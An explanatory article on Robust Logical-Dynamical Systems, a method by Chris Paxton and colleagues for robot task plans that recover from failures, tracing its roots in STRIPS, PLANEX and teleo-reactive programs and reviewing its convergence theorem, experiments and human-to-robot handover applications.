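# Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems: Chris Paxton's work on robot task plans that recover from failure

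## Why fixed plans fail on real robots

A Robust Logical-Dynamical System (RLDS) is a way of writing and running a robot's task plan so that the robot repeats steps whose results have been undone and skips steps that are no longer needed. Chris Paxton, Nathan Ratliff, Clemens Eppner and Dieter Fox, then at NVIDIA, proposed it in 2019. In 2020, Paxton and another group of coauthors added a method that learns to tell from camera images whether the conditions in such a plan hold. Both address tasks with many steps that depend on one another, where much of the engineering goes into deciding what the robot should do after a step fails.

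The running example in this work is a kitchen chore in which a robot arm has to open a drawer, pick up a can, put it in the drawer and close the drawer. In *Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems*, Paxton, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) consider what can change during the task. If the can falls out of the gripper, the robot has to grasp it again. If someone slams the drawer shut, the robot has to put the can down and reopen the drawer. If that person puts the can away, the robot has finished.

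Open-loop execution, which means carrying out a planned sequence without checking whether each step worked, can't handle any of this. After the slip, the arm would move the empty gripper to the drawer, open the gripper and close the drawer. The plan can fail even if no one interferes. If each of the four steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole sequence works only about two times in three.

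Paxton had been working on robot task plans for years by then. At Johns Hopkins University, where he defended his doctoral thesis in 2018, he helped build CoSTAR, a system that combined a user interface, computer vision and planning, and represented tasks as behavior trees (explained below). According to Paxton's *About Me* page, he was at NVIDIA's robotics lab in Seattle from 2018 to 2022, then at Meta's research lab FAIR, and from 2024 at the robot maker Hello Robot. That page is out of date. He leads AI innovation at Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots, according to the announcement of his February 2026 talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *How Close Are We To Generalist Humanoid Robots?* (2026).

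Paxton (2019) explained the motivation in a blog post of August 6, *Robust Task Execution in the Real World*. He wrote that robot perception is noisy and sometimes unreliable, and that execution on real robots is usually nothing like the clean, deterministic runs researchers know from simulation. In the accompanying video he grabs the robot, shoves it, moves the object it is reaching for and undoes work it has finished. The paper argues that if noise and interference are normal, an engineer who writes a separate response to each mishap will never be done, so recovery should follow from the structure of the plan itself.

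### Describing the world in true-or-false statements

A program needs a way to represent "the drawer is shut" before it can detect a shut drawer. Symbolic planning, one of the oldest branches of AI, provides one. A predicate is a true-or-false statement about the world, such as "the drawer is open". In the notation of the 2019 paper, the predicate is_attached_to(end_effector, sugar_box) is true while the gripper holds the sugar box. The logical state is the list of truth values of all the predicates at one moment. An operator is one step of a plan. A planner needs each operator's entry condition, or precondition (what must be true before the step may start), and its effect (what should be true once the step has succeeded). In an RLDS, each operator also has a run condition, which must be true for the step to continue once started, and a policy, the controller that moves the arm.

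The classic planner of this kind is STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) wrote around 1971 for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each STRIPS operator by a precondition, an "add list" of facts the step makes true and a "delete list" of facts it makes false. In the paper's small worked example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjacent room R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the facts it has and fails, so it looks for an operator whose add list would help and finds the one for pushing a box through a door. That operator requires the robot to be in the room with the box. It isn't, so getting there becomes a subgoal. Going through the door achieves the subgoal, and the precondition for that step already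 holds. The finished plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that a committee of planning researchers published in 1998, describes problems in much the same terms. Paxton and colleagues point out that an RLDS task translates easily into PDDL, so an off-the-shelf planner could produce its list of operators. The planner produces only that list, so the program that runs the list has to handle any step that fails.

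### The usual ways to program recovery

Programmers most often write a robot's task plan as a manual script or a finite state machine. In a state machine, each step is a state, and the programmer defines links that determine when the robot moves from one state to another. In the kitchen, nearly every step can lead to every other under the right circumstances. Four steps allow up to twelve links, and ten steps allow ninety. A task can easily reach ten steps, since "pick up the can" alone becomes approaching it, surrounding it with the fingers, closing them and lifting. Paxton and colleagues write that these machines quickly become hard to extend and maintain, because someone has to write every fallback by hand.

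Behavior trees, which came to robotics from video games, do better on this. The leaves of the tree are actions and checks, and the nodes above them decide which leaf runs. For example, a sequence node runs its children in order and stops if one fails, while a selector node tries them until one succeeds. The program keeps re-evaluating the tree as it runs, and a programmer can insert one tree into another without changing either. The 2019 paper keeps the constant re-evaluation but argues that a tree's internal structure can have unexpected effects, so the robot's behavior is often neither transparent nor easy to verify.

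That complaint deserves some weight because it comes from someone who had built a system on behavior trees, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Paxton and his coauthors show that any RLDS has an equivalent behavior tree, and argue that any behavior tree has an equivalent RLDS, given enough extra predicates. So the difference lies in how much the programmer has to write and how easy the result is to analyze. The paper measures neither, and its experiments compare RLDS with fixed sequences and replanning, but never with a behavior tree.

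In task and motion planning, a solver works out the logical steps and the physical movements together. It can therefore handle very complicated problems, such as those where the order of the steps depends on what the arm can reach. To react to a surprise, it generally has to solve the problem again from the new state. Paxton and colleagues object that the computation can make this intractable, and they want to replan only in "the most egregious cases". In 1972, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson wrote that making a whole new plan after every step would remove many problems of execution, but they rejected the idea because it would obviously take too much computation. Computers are much faster now, and replanning took little time in the small simulated kitchen of the 2019 paper, so the objection applies to larger tasks than those in that paper.

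### Checking backward from the goal

What SRI did in place of constant replanning looks remarkably like an RLDS. The STRIPS planner had a companion program, PLANEX, that supervised the robot while it carried out a plan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how it worked. For each step *i* of an *n*-step plan, PLANEX computed a "kernel": the facts that must be true now if the plan is to succeed from step *i* onward. It started from the facts the goal requires, K<sub>n+1</sub>, and worked back:

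K<sub>i</sub> = (facts that step *i* needs) ∪ (facts in K<sub>i+1</sub> that step *i* does not itself add)

In the kitchen example, placing the can requires holding it and having the drawer open. Picking up the can achieves the first condition but not the second, so the kernel for picking up includes "the drawer is open", even though the grasp itself doesn't require it. Before every action, PLANEX tested the kernels from the goal backward and ran the step belonging to the first one that was true. If the can slips while the drawer is open, the kernel for picking up is true and the robot grasps again. If someone else has put the can away and shut the drawer, the goal kernel is true and the robot stops. If the drawer is shut while the robot is still holding the can, and opening it requires an empty hand, no kernel is true. In that case PLANEX called STRIPS for a short plan to make some kernel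 true again, which here would mean putting the can down.

Fikes traces a longer imaginary run in which the robot must push three boxes together using a six-step plan, but its map is wrong in several places. On its way to the first box, it bumps into a box that is not on the map. The kernels have not changed, so PLANEX runs the same step again by a new route. The robot arrives to find no box there, takes a picture and corrects the map, which now shows the first box already next to the second. PLANEX therefore skips the step of pushing them together. Then the door to the next room turns out to be closed. No kernel is true, so STRIPS finds a five-step detour through two other doors, after which the original plan resumes at its last step.

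The 1972 paper stores all the kernels in one "triangle table", so the program doesn't have to prove the same fact twice. It also replaces the names of particular objects with variables, so a different box or door can serve if the first one fails. In a blog post also titled *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Chen describes a 2026 conference paper that used two of the 1972 paper's ideas, the backward computation and the variables, to learn policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

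PLANEX checked the world only between actions. In 1994, Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* described programs that check it continuously. Each program is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule whose condition is true controls the robot for as long as it remains the first true rule. In his program for driving to a location, the robot does nothing if it is at the location, moves if it is facing the location, and otherwise rotates. The move action has no set distance. It ends when the robot reaches the location or is no longer facing it, for example because someone has turned the robot around.

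Nilsson also described two properties that make such a list reliable. Each action, if it continues, should bring about the condition of some rule higher up. The list should also be "complete", meaning that at least one condition is true in every possible situation. A list with both properties always reaches its goal if sensing and actions work without error. Even with errors, it gets there eventually, as long as the environment does not interfere with the actions too often. The 2019 paper's covering condition, that at least one operator can start in every possible state, is the same requirement as completeness. Nilsson acknowledged two drawbacks, which an RLDS shares. The program computes many conditions that are irrelevant at the moment, and its robustness can hide bugs because the list may work rather well despite them.

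The third forerunner comes from control theory and uses no symbols. In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) had a robot with a flat paddle bat a thrown ball past an obstacle and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. No single controller could do this from every starting position and speed of the ball, but each could reliably bring the ball to its own target from a certain region of states, which they pictured as a funnel. They started with the funnel that ends at the final goal and worked backward, adding controllers whose targets lay inside funnels they had already placed. At any moment, the system uses the controller nearest the goal among those whose funnels contain the ball. If something knocks the ball far away, another controller takes over without any special routine, because the system isn't following a "preconceived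 plan". The system cannot recover from a knock that sends the ball outside all the funnels.

In the NVIDIA kitchen, Riemannian Motion Policies serve as those controllers. Many times a second, each policy computes a desired acceleration for some part of the arm, such as toward the can or away from the cabinet, and a weight for how much each direction of motion matters. The software then combines these accelerations, using the weights, into one smooth command.

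So the central rule of an RLDS is to run the step nearest the goal whose conditions hold. That rule was 48 years old in 2019, and the method of computing those conditions backward from the goal was essentially just as old. Paxton and colleagues cite the original STRIPS paper, the juggling robot and a 2016 paper relating behavior trees to teleo-reactive programs, but not the triangle tables or Nilsson's 1994 paper. Someone who read only their account would overestimate how much of the approach was new.

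Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems extend earlier work by combining symbolic planning with feedback control. A symbolic planner can supply the steps, and fast feedback controllers carry them out on a seven-jointed arm that has to find its objects by camera. The systems also separate the condition for starting a step from the condition for continuing it, called the run condition. Nilsson had assumed that his conditions came with enough slack to stop a robot from switching back and forth between two rules. With a separate run condition, the programmer can write that slack into the plan, so an arm already in the middle of a grasp may continue in a state where it would not have been allowed to start one.

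The 2019 paper also adds a probabilistic analysis, including a bound on how many steps the robot should expect to take. Nilsson had claimed only that a robot reaches its goal if actions "usually" have their normal effects. In a footnote, he declined to define "usually" but remarked that "a probabilistic analysis could be given".

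## How a robust logical-dynamical system works

An RLDS consists of a list of operators and a short loop that decides, many times a second, which of them controls the arm. Paxton and colleagues define an operator by four parts:

o = (L<sub>P</sub>, L<sub>R</sub>, L<sub>E</sub>, π)

L<sub>P</sub> is the entry condition, L<sub>R</sub> the run condition, L<sub>E</sub> the effect and π the policy. Each condition is usually a list of predicates that must all be true. The policy must move the world from any state where L<sub>R</sub> holds toward one where L<sub>E</sub> holds. It can be a hand-written controller, a network trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, or a path from a motion planner, because the loop doesn't depend on how the policy works internally.

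The operators form a chain if every neighboring pair satisfies one rule:

L<sub>E</sub>(i) ⇒ L<sub>P</sub>(i+1) ⇒ L<sub>R</sub>(i+1)

Whenever operator *i* has succeeded, operator *i*+1 may start, and whenever an operator may start, it may also continue. For this to work, L<sub>E</sub> has to include everything that is true when the operator ends, even facts the operator did not change. For instance, opening a drawer doesn't empty the gripper, but the next operator may need an empty gripper.

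Grasping an object in the NVIDIA kitchen takes three operators in sequence. "Approach" brings the hand into a cylindrical region around the line from a standoff point to a good grasp position. "Cage" moves the hand forward until its fingers surround the object, within a margin of error, and "grasp" closes them. The software stores several good grasps for each object and chooses among them by how far the hand would have to move and turn. If someone turns the object around, the robot may therefore grasp it differently the next time.

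### The execution loop

Algorithm 1 in the 2019 paper is the loop that runs the chain. It repeats these steps 10 to 30 times a second until the goal is true:

1. Get the latest estimate of where the robot and the objects are.
2. Compute the truth value of every predicate.
3. Go through the operators from last to first. For the operator that is already running, test the run condition. For any other, test the entry condition. Stop at the first one that passes.
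4. Let that operator's policy move the arm for one time step.

Since the scan begins at the end of the list, a later operator can always take over from the one that is running. An earlier operator can take over only when the running operator's run condition fails. The loop stores only which operator ran last, so it behaves the same whether the robot or a person opened the drawer.

The separate run condition keeps the arm from switching rapidly between steps. Suppose "cage" may start once the hand is within 2 centimeters of the line to the can, and the camera's estimate of the can's position jitters by a centimeter. Near the 2-centimeter boundary, one reading can put the hand inside and the next outside. If "cage" used the same condition to start and to continue, control could pass back and forth between "cage" and "approach" several times a second. A run condition of 4 centimeters prevents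 this, because the jitter is too small to end a step that has begun. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. According to Paxton and colleagues, the two conditions are identical in many practical cases, so the programmer adds slack only where the robot needs it. Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, get a similar effect with a delay. A controller that has lost control because of some risk regains it only after the risk has been absent for a set number of seconds.

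An operator's position in the list determines its priority, which need not match the order in time. A programmer can therefore place evasive reactions, such as pulling the arm back when a person's hand comes too close, after the operator that reaches the goal. The scan tests these reactions first, so they run whenever their entry conditions hold, even if they don't bring the goal nearer. Once the danger has passed, the scan selects whichever ordinary step fits the new state.

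NVIDIA's *Walkthrough*, a block-stacking tutorial for the company's robot simulator Isaac Sim, uses priority in this way. It lists three steps for picking up a block, from lowest to highest priority: reach for the block, pick it up, and open the gripper. If the gripper is not open, the robot opens it. If the gripper is open and the block is between the fingers, the robot picks the block up. Otherwise, it reaches for the block. Because picking up a block involves closing the gripper, a new decision at that moment could interrupt the grasp. The pick step therefore locks decision-making while the robot closes the fingers for half a second and lifts for a quarter of a second.

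### How much the equivalence with behavior trees means

Paxton and colleagues claim that an RLDS and a behavior tree can each do what the other does, and they support this with a few sentences and a diagram. The tree in the diagram uses nodes with memory to record that an operator has passed its entry condition.

*An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2021) gives a way to judge the claim, although it does not discuss RLDS. It compares which behaviors different kinds of program can produce from the same conditions and actions. Behavior trees without memory, decision trees and teleo-reactive programs can all produce the same behaviors, because each selects its action from the current input alone. Finite state machines can produce strictly more, because they store their current state. Behavior trees with the usual memory nodes fall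 in between. If the programmer may add a variable that the program can read and write, all of these architectures can produce the same behaviors. A behavior tree can then imitate any state machine by storing the machine's current state in the variable and having one branch for each state.

An RLDS whose entry and run conditions are identical chooses from the current logical state alone, as memoryless trees and Nilsson's rule lists do. Colledanchise and Ögren had already proved in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) that trees can reproduce such lists. An RLDS with separate run conditions also depends on which operator ran last, so the equivalent tree needs memory. Turning an arbitrary tree into an RLDS requires extra predicates that describe the tree's internal operations, and adding variables of this kind can make any of these notations equivalent. The same method would let an RLDS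 imitate any finite state machine, the kind of program it was meant to improve on. The claim that RLDSs and behavior trees are equivalent is therefore right, but it is a weak reason for choosing one notation over another. Biggar and colleagues also argue that a tree that imitates a state machine through a stored variable is harder to read than the state machine itself, and an RLDS built this way would probably have the same drawback.

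### Computing the missing conditions

Algorithm 1 works only if the conditions of different operators are compatible, and conditions written for general use usually aren't. For example, "close the drawer" requires an open drawer and an empty gripper. Both conditions hold as soon as the robot has opened the drawer, and "close" takes priority because it comes last in the list, so the robot would open and close the drawer forever. "Pick up the can" would also outrank "open the drawer" at the start, leaving the robot holding the can in front of a closed drawer.

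Algorithm 2 adds what is missing. Paxton and colleagues call the additions implicit conditions, L<sub>I</sub>, and compute them backward from the goal:

L<sub>I</sub>(i) = everything in L<sub>P</sub>(i+1) ∪ L<sub>I</sub>(i+1) that is not in L<sub>E</sub>(i)

For the last operator, the goal replaces L<sub>P</sub>(i+1), and L<sub>I</sub>(i+1) is empty. L<sub>E</sub> here lists only what a step changes. The program adds L<sub>I</sub> to both the entry condition and the run condition. The resulting entry condition is the same as a PLANEX kernel, in a different notation.

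Here is the result for a simplified version of the drawer task. The goal is "can in drawer" and "drawer shut", and "shut" means anything short of open.

| Step | Needs in any case | Gains from Algorithm 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | drawer shut, gripper empty | nothing | drawer open |
| 2. Pick | gripper empty, can within reach | drawer open | holding can |
| 3. Place | holding can, drawer open | nothing new | can in drawer, gripper empty |
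| 4. Close | drawer open, gripper empty | can in drawer | drawer shut |

The calculation starts at the bottom with "close", which shuts the drawer. That is half of the goal, so the other half, "can in drawer", becomes a condition of "close". "Place" puts the can in the drawer and empties the gripper, which meets two of the conditions of "close". The remaining one, "drawer open", is already a condition of "place". "Pick" meets the condition that the gripper holds the can, but it doesn't open the drawer, so "drawer open" becomes a condition of "pick" too.

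For "open", the formula leaves "gripper empty" and "can within reach". The most general version of the method drops both, because it keeps only conditions that an earlier step produces. Opening the drawer itself still requires an empty gripper, but the robot may now open it while the can is out of reach, in case someone brings the can back.

The robot can respond to events that no one has written a rule for. If the can slips onto the counter on its way to the drawer, "pick" is the last operator in the list that may start, so the robot picks up the can again, as it would under PLANEX. If a person drops the can into the open drawer while the robot is still reaching for it, all three conditions for "close" become true. "Close" outranks "pick", so the robot switches to "close" within about a tenth of a second and shuts the drawer.

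### States in which nothing can start

If someone shuts the drawer while the robot is holding the can, no step in the table can start, as with the PLANEX kernels. PLANEX called its planner at that point. The programmer of an RLDS can avoid replanning by adding a fifth operator, "put down", at the head of the list, with "holding can" as its entry condition and "gripper empty" as its effect. The robot then puts the can down, opens the drawer and continues with the task. "Put down" doesn't interfere with a normal run, because "place" takes priority over it whenever the drawer is open.

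The covering condition, which requires that in every possible state at least one operator can start, is harder to meet than it looks. If the can rolls off the counter onto the floor while the drawer is open, none of the five operators can start. The programmer could formally meet the condition by adding an operator that can always start, such as "wait", but waiting doesn't get the can off the floor. Rotating, the last rule in Nilsson's driving program, can also always start, and it eventually points the robot at its target. Every operator also needs a real chance of achieving its effect, and Theorem 1 makes that requirement precise.

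### The convergence guarantee

The theorem calls a transition between operators controlled if the running operator achieves its effect, and uncontrolled if that operator's run condition fails first. If every operator in a chain of N produces a controlled transition with probability at least p, where p is greater than zero, then the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of transitions is at most N/p<sup>N</sup>.

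From the first operator, the chance of N controlled transitions in a row is at least p<sup>N</sup>. An uncontrolled transition can at worst return the robot to the start, so each new attempt also succeeds with probability at least p<sup>N</sup>. The chance that *k* attempts in a row all fail is at most (1 − p<sup>N</sup>)<sup>k</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. The expected number of attempts is at most 1/p<sup>N</sup>, and each takes at most N transitions, which proves the bound.

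For five steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 8.47 transitions, compared with 5 for a run without failures. The real average is lower because the bound includes N transitions for every failed attempt, although many attempts fail sooner, and is based on the assumption that every failure sends the robot back to the start. The exact averages in the next table are this report's own calculations for two simple patterns of failure. In the first, every failure sends the robot back to the first step, and the average is (p<sup>−N</sup> − 1)/(1 − p). In the second, a failure sends the robot back one step, or leaves it at the first step if it is already there.

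| With p = 0.9 | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from Theorem 1 | 8.47 | about 165 |
| Average if every failure means starting over | 6.94 | about 72 |
| Average if every failure costs one step | 6.09 | about 25 |
| Chance of a first run with no failure | 59% | 12% |

The number of transitions in a long plan depends heavily on how far a typical failure sets the robot back. A can that slips on the way to the drawer sets it back one step, while a drawer slammed shut when the robot is holding the can sends it back to the start of the list. A 20-step plan whose failures are mostly slips would take only about a quarter more transitions than a perfect run, though the theorem alone would allow eight times as many.

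The theorem concerns the number of transitions, not how long each one takes. A policy that hovers over the can forever, without grasping it or violating its run condition, never makes a transition. Paxton and colleagues mention that listing the effects lets a program detect when a policy has failed to reach its goal after some time, but Algorithm 1 has no timer.

Sprague and Ögren do prove a time limit, for behavior trees. Their theorem allows cycles, such as a survey robot repeatedly returning to its charger. If every cycle ends within a known time, and each controller achieves its goal in finite time from the states it was designed for, the tree reaches its goal within a time they can calculate. They also show how to add an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, without losing the guarantee, by having a controller with known behavior take over after a set time. Their result doesn't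 replace Theorem 1, because a robot that drops the can at random may keep dropping it for any length of time, so the most anyone can give is a probability that it will succeed.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The robot has to read its predicates correctly. If the vision software mistakes something else for a can in the drawer, the robot shuts the empty drawer, finds that both parts of the goal are true and stops. A momentary misreading usually does less harm than a lasting one. It may start the wrong step, but the robot gets back on course at the next correct reading, so the error amounts to one more uncontrolled transition.

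The logical state also has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next, a requirement called the Markov property. In an example from NVIDIA's tutorial, a newly placed block may be crooked by too little for the camera to see. The robot could pinch the block straight and then set a flag, is_aligned, to record this for the loop to use. (The demonstration sets the flag but leaves out the pinching.) But if someone then nudges the block slightly, the flag stays true and the robot builds on a crooked block. Such flags also make a program harder to follow. In an example from Biggar and colleagues, the robot walks through a door only if it has opened the door itself, so nobody can tell from the program and an open door what the robot will do.

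The hardest assumption to check is that p stays above zero on every retry, including the tenth try after nine failures. Suppose a grasp works in 90 out of 100 trials. It may have a 90% chance of working each time, so a second try will usually succeed after a failure. Or it may always work in 90 of the positions tested and never in the other ten, perhaps because the camera misjudges the can's position there by the same 3 centimeters every time. In those ten positions p is zero, so retrying doesn't help. You can't tell from the overall success rate whether the theorem applies, because the rate is the same in both cases. Algorithm 1 has no retry limit, unlike some later systems, so with a persistent error the robot would keep closing its fingers beside the can until someone stopped it.

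## Tests against fixed plans and replanning, and later use

Paxton and colleagues first tested their method in a simulated kitchen, where a retry could fix most failures. The robot had to put a random selection of three objects (a can of Spam, a sugar box and a tomato soup can) into one of two drawers, also chosen at random. Each object needed a different grasp and started at a random spot within the arm's reach.

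The researchers compared three ways of running a plan. Linear execution goes through the operators in order. At each moment it tests whether the next operator may start and, if not, whether the current one may continue. If neither may, the trial fails. Linear execution with replanning calls the planner at that point and begins a new plan from the current state. Reactive execution is the RLDS loop, which can jump to any operator in the list. (The paper's text has the descriptions of the two linear methods the wrong way round.)

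The researchers ran each method ten times undisturbed and ten times with interference. In the interference trials, they paused the simulation five seconds after the robot first opened a drawer, pushed the drawer back in by a random amount, then resumed.

| | Success, undisturbed | Time (s) | Success, with interference | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% | 56.1 ± 8.7 | 0% | none finished |
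| Linear with replanning | 100% | 56.7 ± 7.3 | 100% | 83.8 ± 14.1 |
| Reactive (RLDS) | 100% | 52.2 ± 7.9 | 100% | 78.5 ± 9.8 |

Ten successes against none is strong evidence that a robot needs some way to recover from interference. The result was also nearly inevitable in this test, because once the drawer is shut the robot has to reopen it, and linear execution can't go back to an earlier step.

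The undisturbed result is less clear because the paper's table gives 60% as the success rate for linear execution, while its text gives 60% as the failure rate. With so few trials, the discrepancy matters. If all the methods were equally good, a gap as large as six successes out of ten against ten out of ten would occur in about 9% of experiments. For four out of ten against ten out of ten, the figure is about 1%. The replanning counts favor the text's version. The planner intervenes exactly when plain linear execution would have failed, and it did so seven times in the ten undisturbed trials. But those seven interventions could have occurred in only four trials, which would match the table, so the counts don't settle which version is correct.

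The experiment found little difference between reactive execution and replanning. Both always succeeded, and the RLDS was about 5 seconds faster in each condition. If the ± values are standard deviations, chance alone would produce gaps this large in about one experiment in five without interference and one in three with it. In the table caption, the researchers call reactive plans more efficient than replanning, but they acknowledge in the text that replanning did not make a significant difference to execution time. There was little replanning, at 1.8 new plans per trial with interference, and the researchers had restricted the set of operators to keep planning fast.

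Ten successes in ten trials are also too few to distinguish a very reliable system from a fairly unreliable one. A robot with a true success rate of 69% would succeed ten times in a row about one time in forty.

The experiment also did not include open-loop execution, since even the linear method checks its conditions. In a typical failure, the hand reached the can of spam at a slightly bad angle, the conditions for the next step were not quite met, and linear execution got stuck. The RLDS backed off and tried the grasp again. An open-loop script would have closed the fingers anyway and might sometimes have picked up the can, so the linear results don't measure how much ignoring feedback altogether hurts performance.

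Paxton and colleagues then tested a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm in a real kitchen, where it had to put a can of Spam in a drawer. The robot now had to find the can by camera and estimate its own position relative to that camera, so they added operators for retracting the arm and for detecting and tracking objects. A person shoved the drawer closed, pushed the robot's hand as it reached for the handle or the can, and moved the can out of the way. They report that the robot recognized all of these problems and retried the necessary steps. They don't report how many runs they did or how many succeeded, so the test shows that recovery is possible on a real arm but not how often it works.

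### When the plan itself has to change

*CSubBT* (2025) presents another reactive way of executing plans, and its experiments give some support to the objection that replanning takes too much computation in larger tasks. A robot collected objects from a table while errors in perception forced it to adjust. With one object, reactive execution and replanning took about the same time, but reactive execution became faster than replanning as the number of objects grew. The new method was about as fast as an ordinary reactive behavior tree, so the advantage seems to come from reacting without making a new plan, regardless of the notation used.

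An RLDS saves this time by choosing only from its list of operators, so it gets stuck when the list lacks a step it needs, as with the can on the floor. *Logic Learning from Demonstrations for Multi-step Manipulation Tasks in Dynamic Environments* (2024) criticizes RLDS for this, while treating it as the closest earlier work. The paper's own method replans during execution, and in its experiments reacted better than an RLDS to various levels of disturbance. *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real* (2024) presents replanning as unavoidable when the robot's own actions may fail to finish.

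While working on RLDS, Paxton also worked on replanning with researchers at MIT and NVIDIA. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) describes their system for kitchen tasks in which the robot doesn't know where things are. In an RLDS, "block in drawer" must be either true or false. The 2019 system instead keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the places where the block could be. It stores this belief as a set of weighted guesses and updates the weights after each look. If the robot looks in an open drawer and doesn't see the block, every other possible location becomes more likely.

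Looking is an action like any other, with a cost that depends on how likely it is to work. If an action costs *c*, each failure costs *c′* to recover from, and the chance of success is *p*, the planner charges

*c* + *c′*(1/*p* − 1)

With both costs set to 1, looking in a place costs 4 if the chance of finding the block there is 25%, and 2 if the chance is 50%. An ordinary planner that minimizes total cost will therefore look in likely places first, and it will move a box out of the way when the box probably hides the block.

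The robot makes a new plan after every action. If this is done carelessly, the robot can keep replanning forever without reaching its goal, even if nothing goes wrong. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that plans to drive to an object, move its arm and pick the object up. The robot drives to the right place and replans. The new plan happens to use a slightly different parking spot, so it also starts with driving, and the next plan might too.

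One solution is to require each plan to be shorter than the last. If every action has some chance of working and no mistake is irreversible, the robot reaches its goal with probability 1, much as in the convergence theorem for RLDS. To save computation, Garrett and colleagues also make the planner reuse the unexecuted part of the old plan. The sequence of actions, the objects and the grasps stay fixed, while positions and paths can change to fit what the robot has just seen. If the planner finds no such plan within a time limit, it plans from scratch. With a separate shortcut, called deferral, the planner works out a movement's detailed path only when the robot is about to make it.

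They tested both ideas on 25 random simulated problems for each of four tasks, with at most ten minutes of planning per problem. In "inspect", the robot must check that a block is in the bottom drawer and leave the drawer closed. In "stow", it must remove a sugar box from a drawer so that the drawer can close over the block. In "swap", the block turns out to be in the wrong drawer. In "cook", the robot must find the block behind other boxes, put it on a stove and switch the stove on and off. The table gives the success rate and the average total planning time for successful runs only.

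| Task | Neither idea | Reuse only | Deferral only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 96%, 41 s | 100%, 45 s | 100%, 32 s | 100%, 26 s |
| Stow | 80%, 124 s | 88%, 226 s | 88%, 92 s | 88%, 108 s |
| Swap | 52%, 190 s | 40%, 484 s | 60%, 105 s | 80%, 232 s |
| Cook | 20%, 375 s | 40%, 406 s | 56%, 249 s | 100%, 203 s |

The combination did best or tied for best on every task, but reusing the old plan on its own raised the average planning time on all four tasks and lowered the success rate on "swap". The lower success rate may be because "swap" is the task where the first plan is usually wrong. The robot opens the bottom drawer, finds no block, and then loses time trying to reuse a plan that assumed there was one.

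Replanning can be slow. Planning alone took minutes here, while a whole run in the 2019 kitchen took under 90 seconds. But much of that time went into reasoning about hidden objects and collision-free movements, which an RLDS leaves to the programmer or to its policies. Nobody ran an RLDS on these four tasks. A programmer could add a predicate such as "bottom drawer inspected" and an operator for each place to look, but would then have to work out in advance the search that Garrett's planner generates automatically.

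### Taking objects from people

Yang, Paxton and colleagues at NVIDIA next used an RLDS for a robot that takes small blocks from people's hands, described in *Human Grasp Classification for Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers* (2020). Interference is normal in this task because a person is holding the object. A neural network uses the 3D points that a depth camera records around the hand to classify it as holding the block in one of five ways or as empty. Each type of grip has a preferred direction for the robot to approach from to avoid the fingers.

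The task plan has nine operators, and the robot checks their conditions ten times a second. It waits until a hand holding a block has been still over the table for half a second, looks for a feasible grasp, plans and follows a path to a point just short of the hand, takes the block and drops it on the table. Two operators near the top of the priority order handle people who behave unexpectedly. One returns the robot to its waiting position if the hand moves away or lets go of the block, and the other backs the arm off when a hand comes within 20 centimeters, unless the robot is already lined up for a grasp. The highest-priority operator applies when the program has recorded that the robot holds a block but the fingers have closed completely. There can't be a block between them, so the robot clears the record and tries again.

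Unlike the 2019 kitchen system, this one plans whole paths in advance, which the researchers considered safer around people. If the block moves too far while the arm is on its way, the path becomes invalid and the loop goes back to searching for a grasp. This RLDS therefore keeps replanning its movements, but its list of operators stays the same.

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the robot's grasp. With one fixed orientation, 66.7% of grasp attempts succeeded. The figure was 80% with an off-the-shelf estimate of the hand's pose and 100% with the new classifier. All three versions ran the same task plan, so the comparison measures perception rather than RLDS.

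Nine people then tried the robot, first holding the blocks however they liked, then after a demonstration of the five grips, and finally while counting the faces in a music video. Over all three rounds, only 33.6% of planned approaches reached the hand, but the robot kept trying, and a trial still took only 26 seconds on average. Overall, 73.6% of grasps succeeded, with a rate of 90% right after the demonstration and 67.9% when people were distracted. Participants mostly said they worked fluently with the robot.

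Several people also complained of pinched fingers, and one switched to holding the blocks on an open palm to be safe. The theory behind RLDS does not account for this kind of failure. Its theorem treats a missed grasp as an uncontrolled transition, whether or not the robot pinched someone.

In the follow-up, *Reactive Human-to-Robot Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Yang, Paxton and colleagues, 2020), the robot no longer needed prior information about the object. The software identifies the hand in the image and treats the other nearby points as the object. It then generates possible grasps with another neural network, discards those that would touch the hand, and adjusts the grasps as the object moves. The task plan shrank to four stages: wait, approach, grasp and drop.

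Six people from the lab handed the robot ten household objects, including a newspaper, a mug and a pen. The robot eventually took every object from every person without touching a hand, and the average success rate per attempt was 81.8%. The pen (50%) and the mug (54.5%) had the lowest rates. In a separate test, the researchers turned objects after the robot had started moving. All attempts succeeded for turns of up to 45 degrees, and 69% succeeded for turns of up to 90 degrees.

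Some of the failures came from persistent errors. Dark surfaces absorb the camera's infrared light, so a dark object may be missing from the 3D points. At other times the software mistook the object for part of the hand. In both cases the robot found no grasp and didn't try to take the object.

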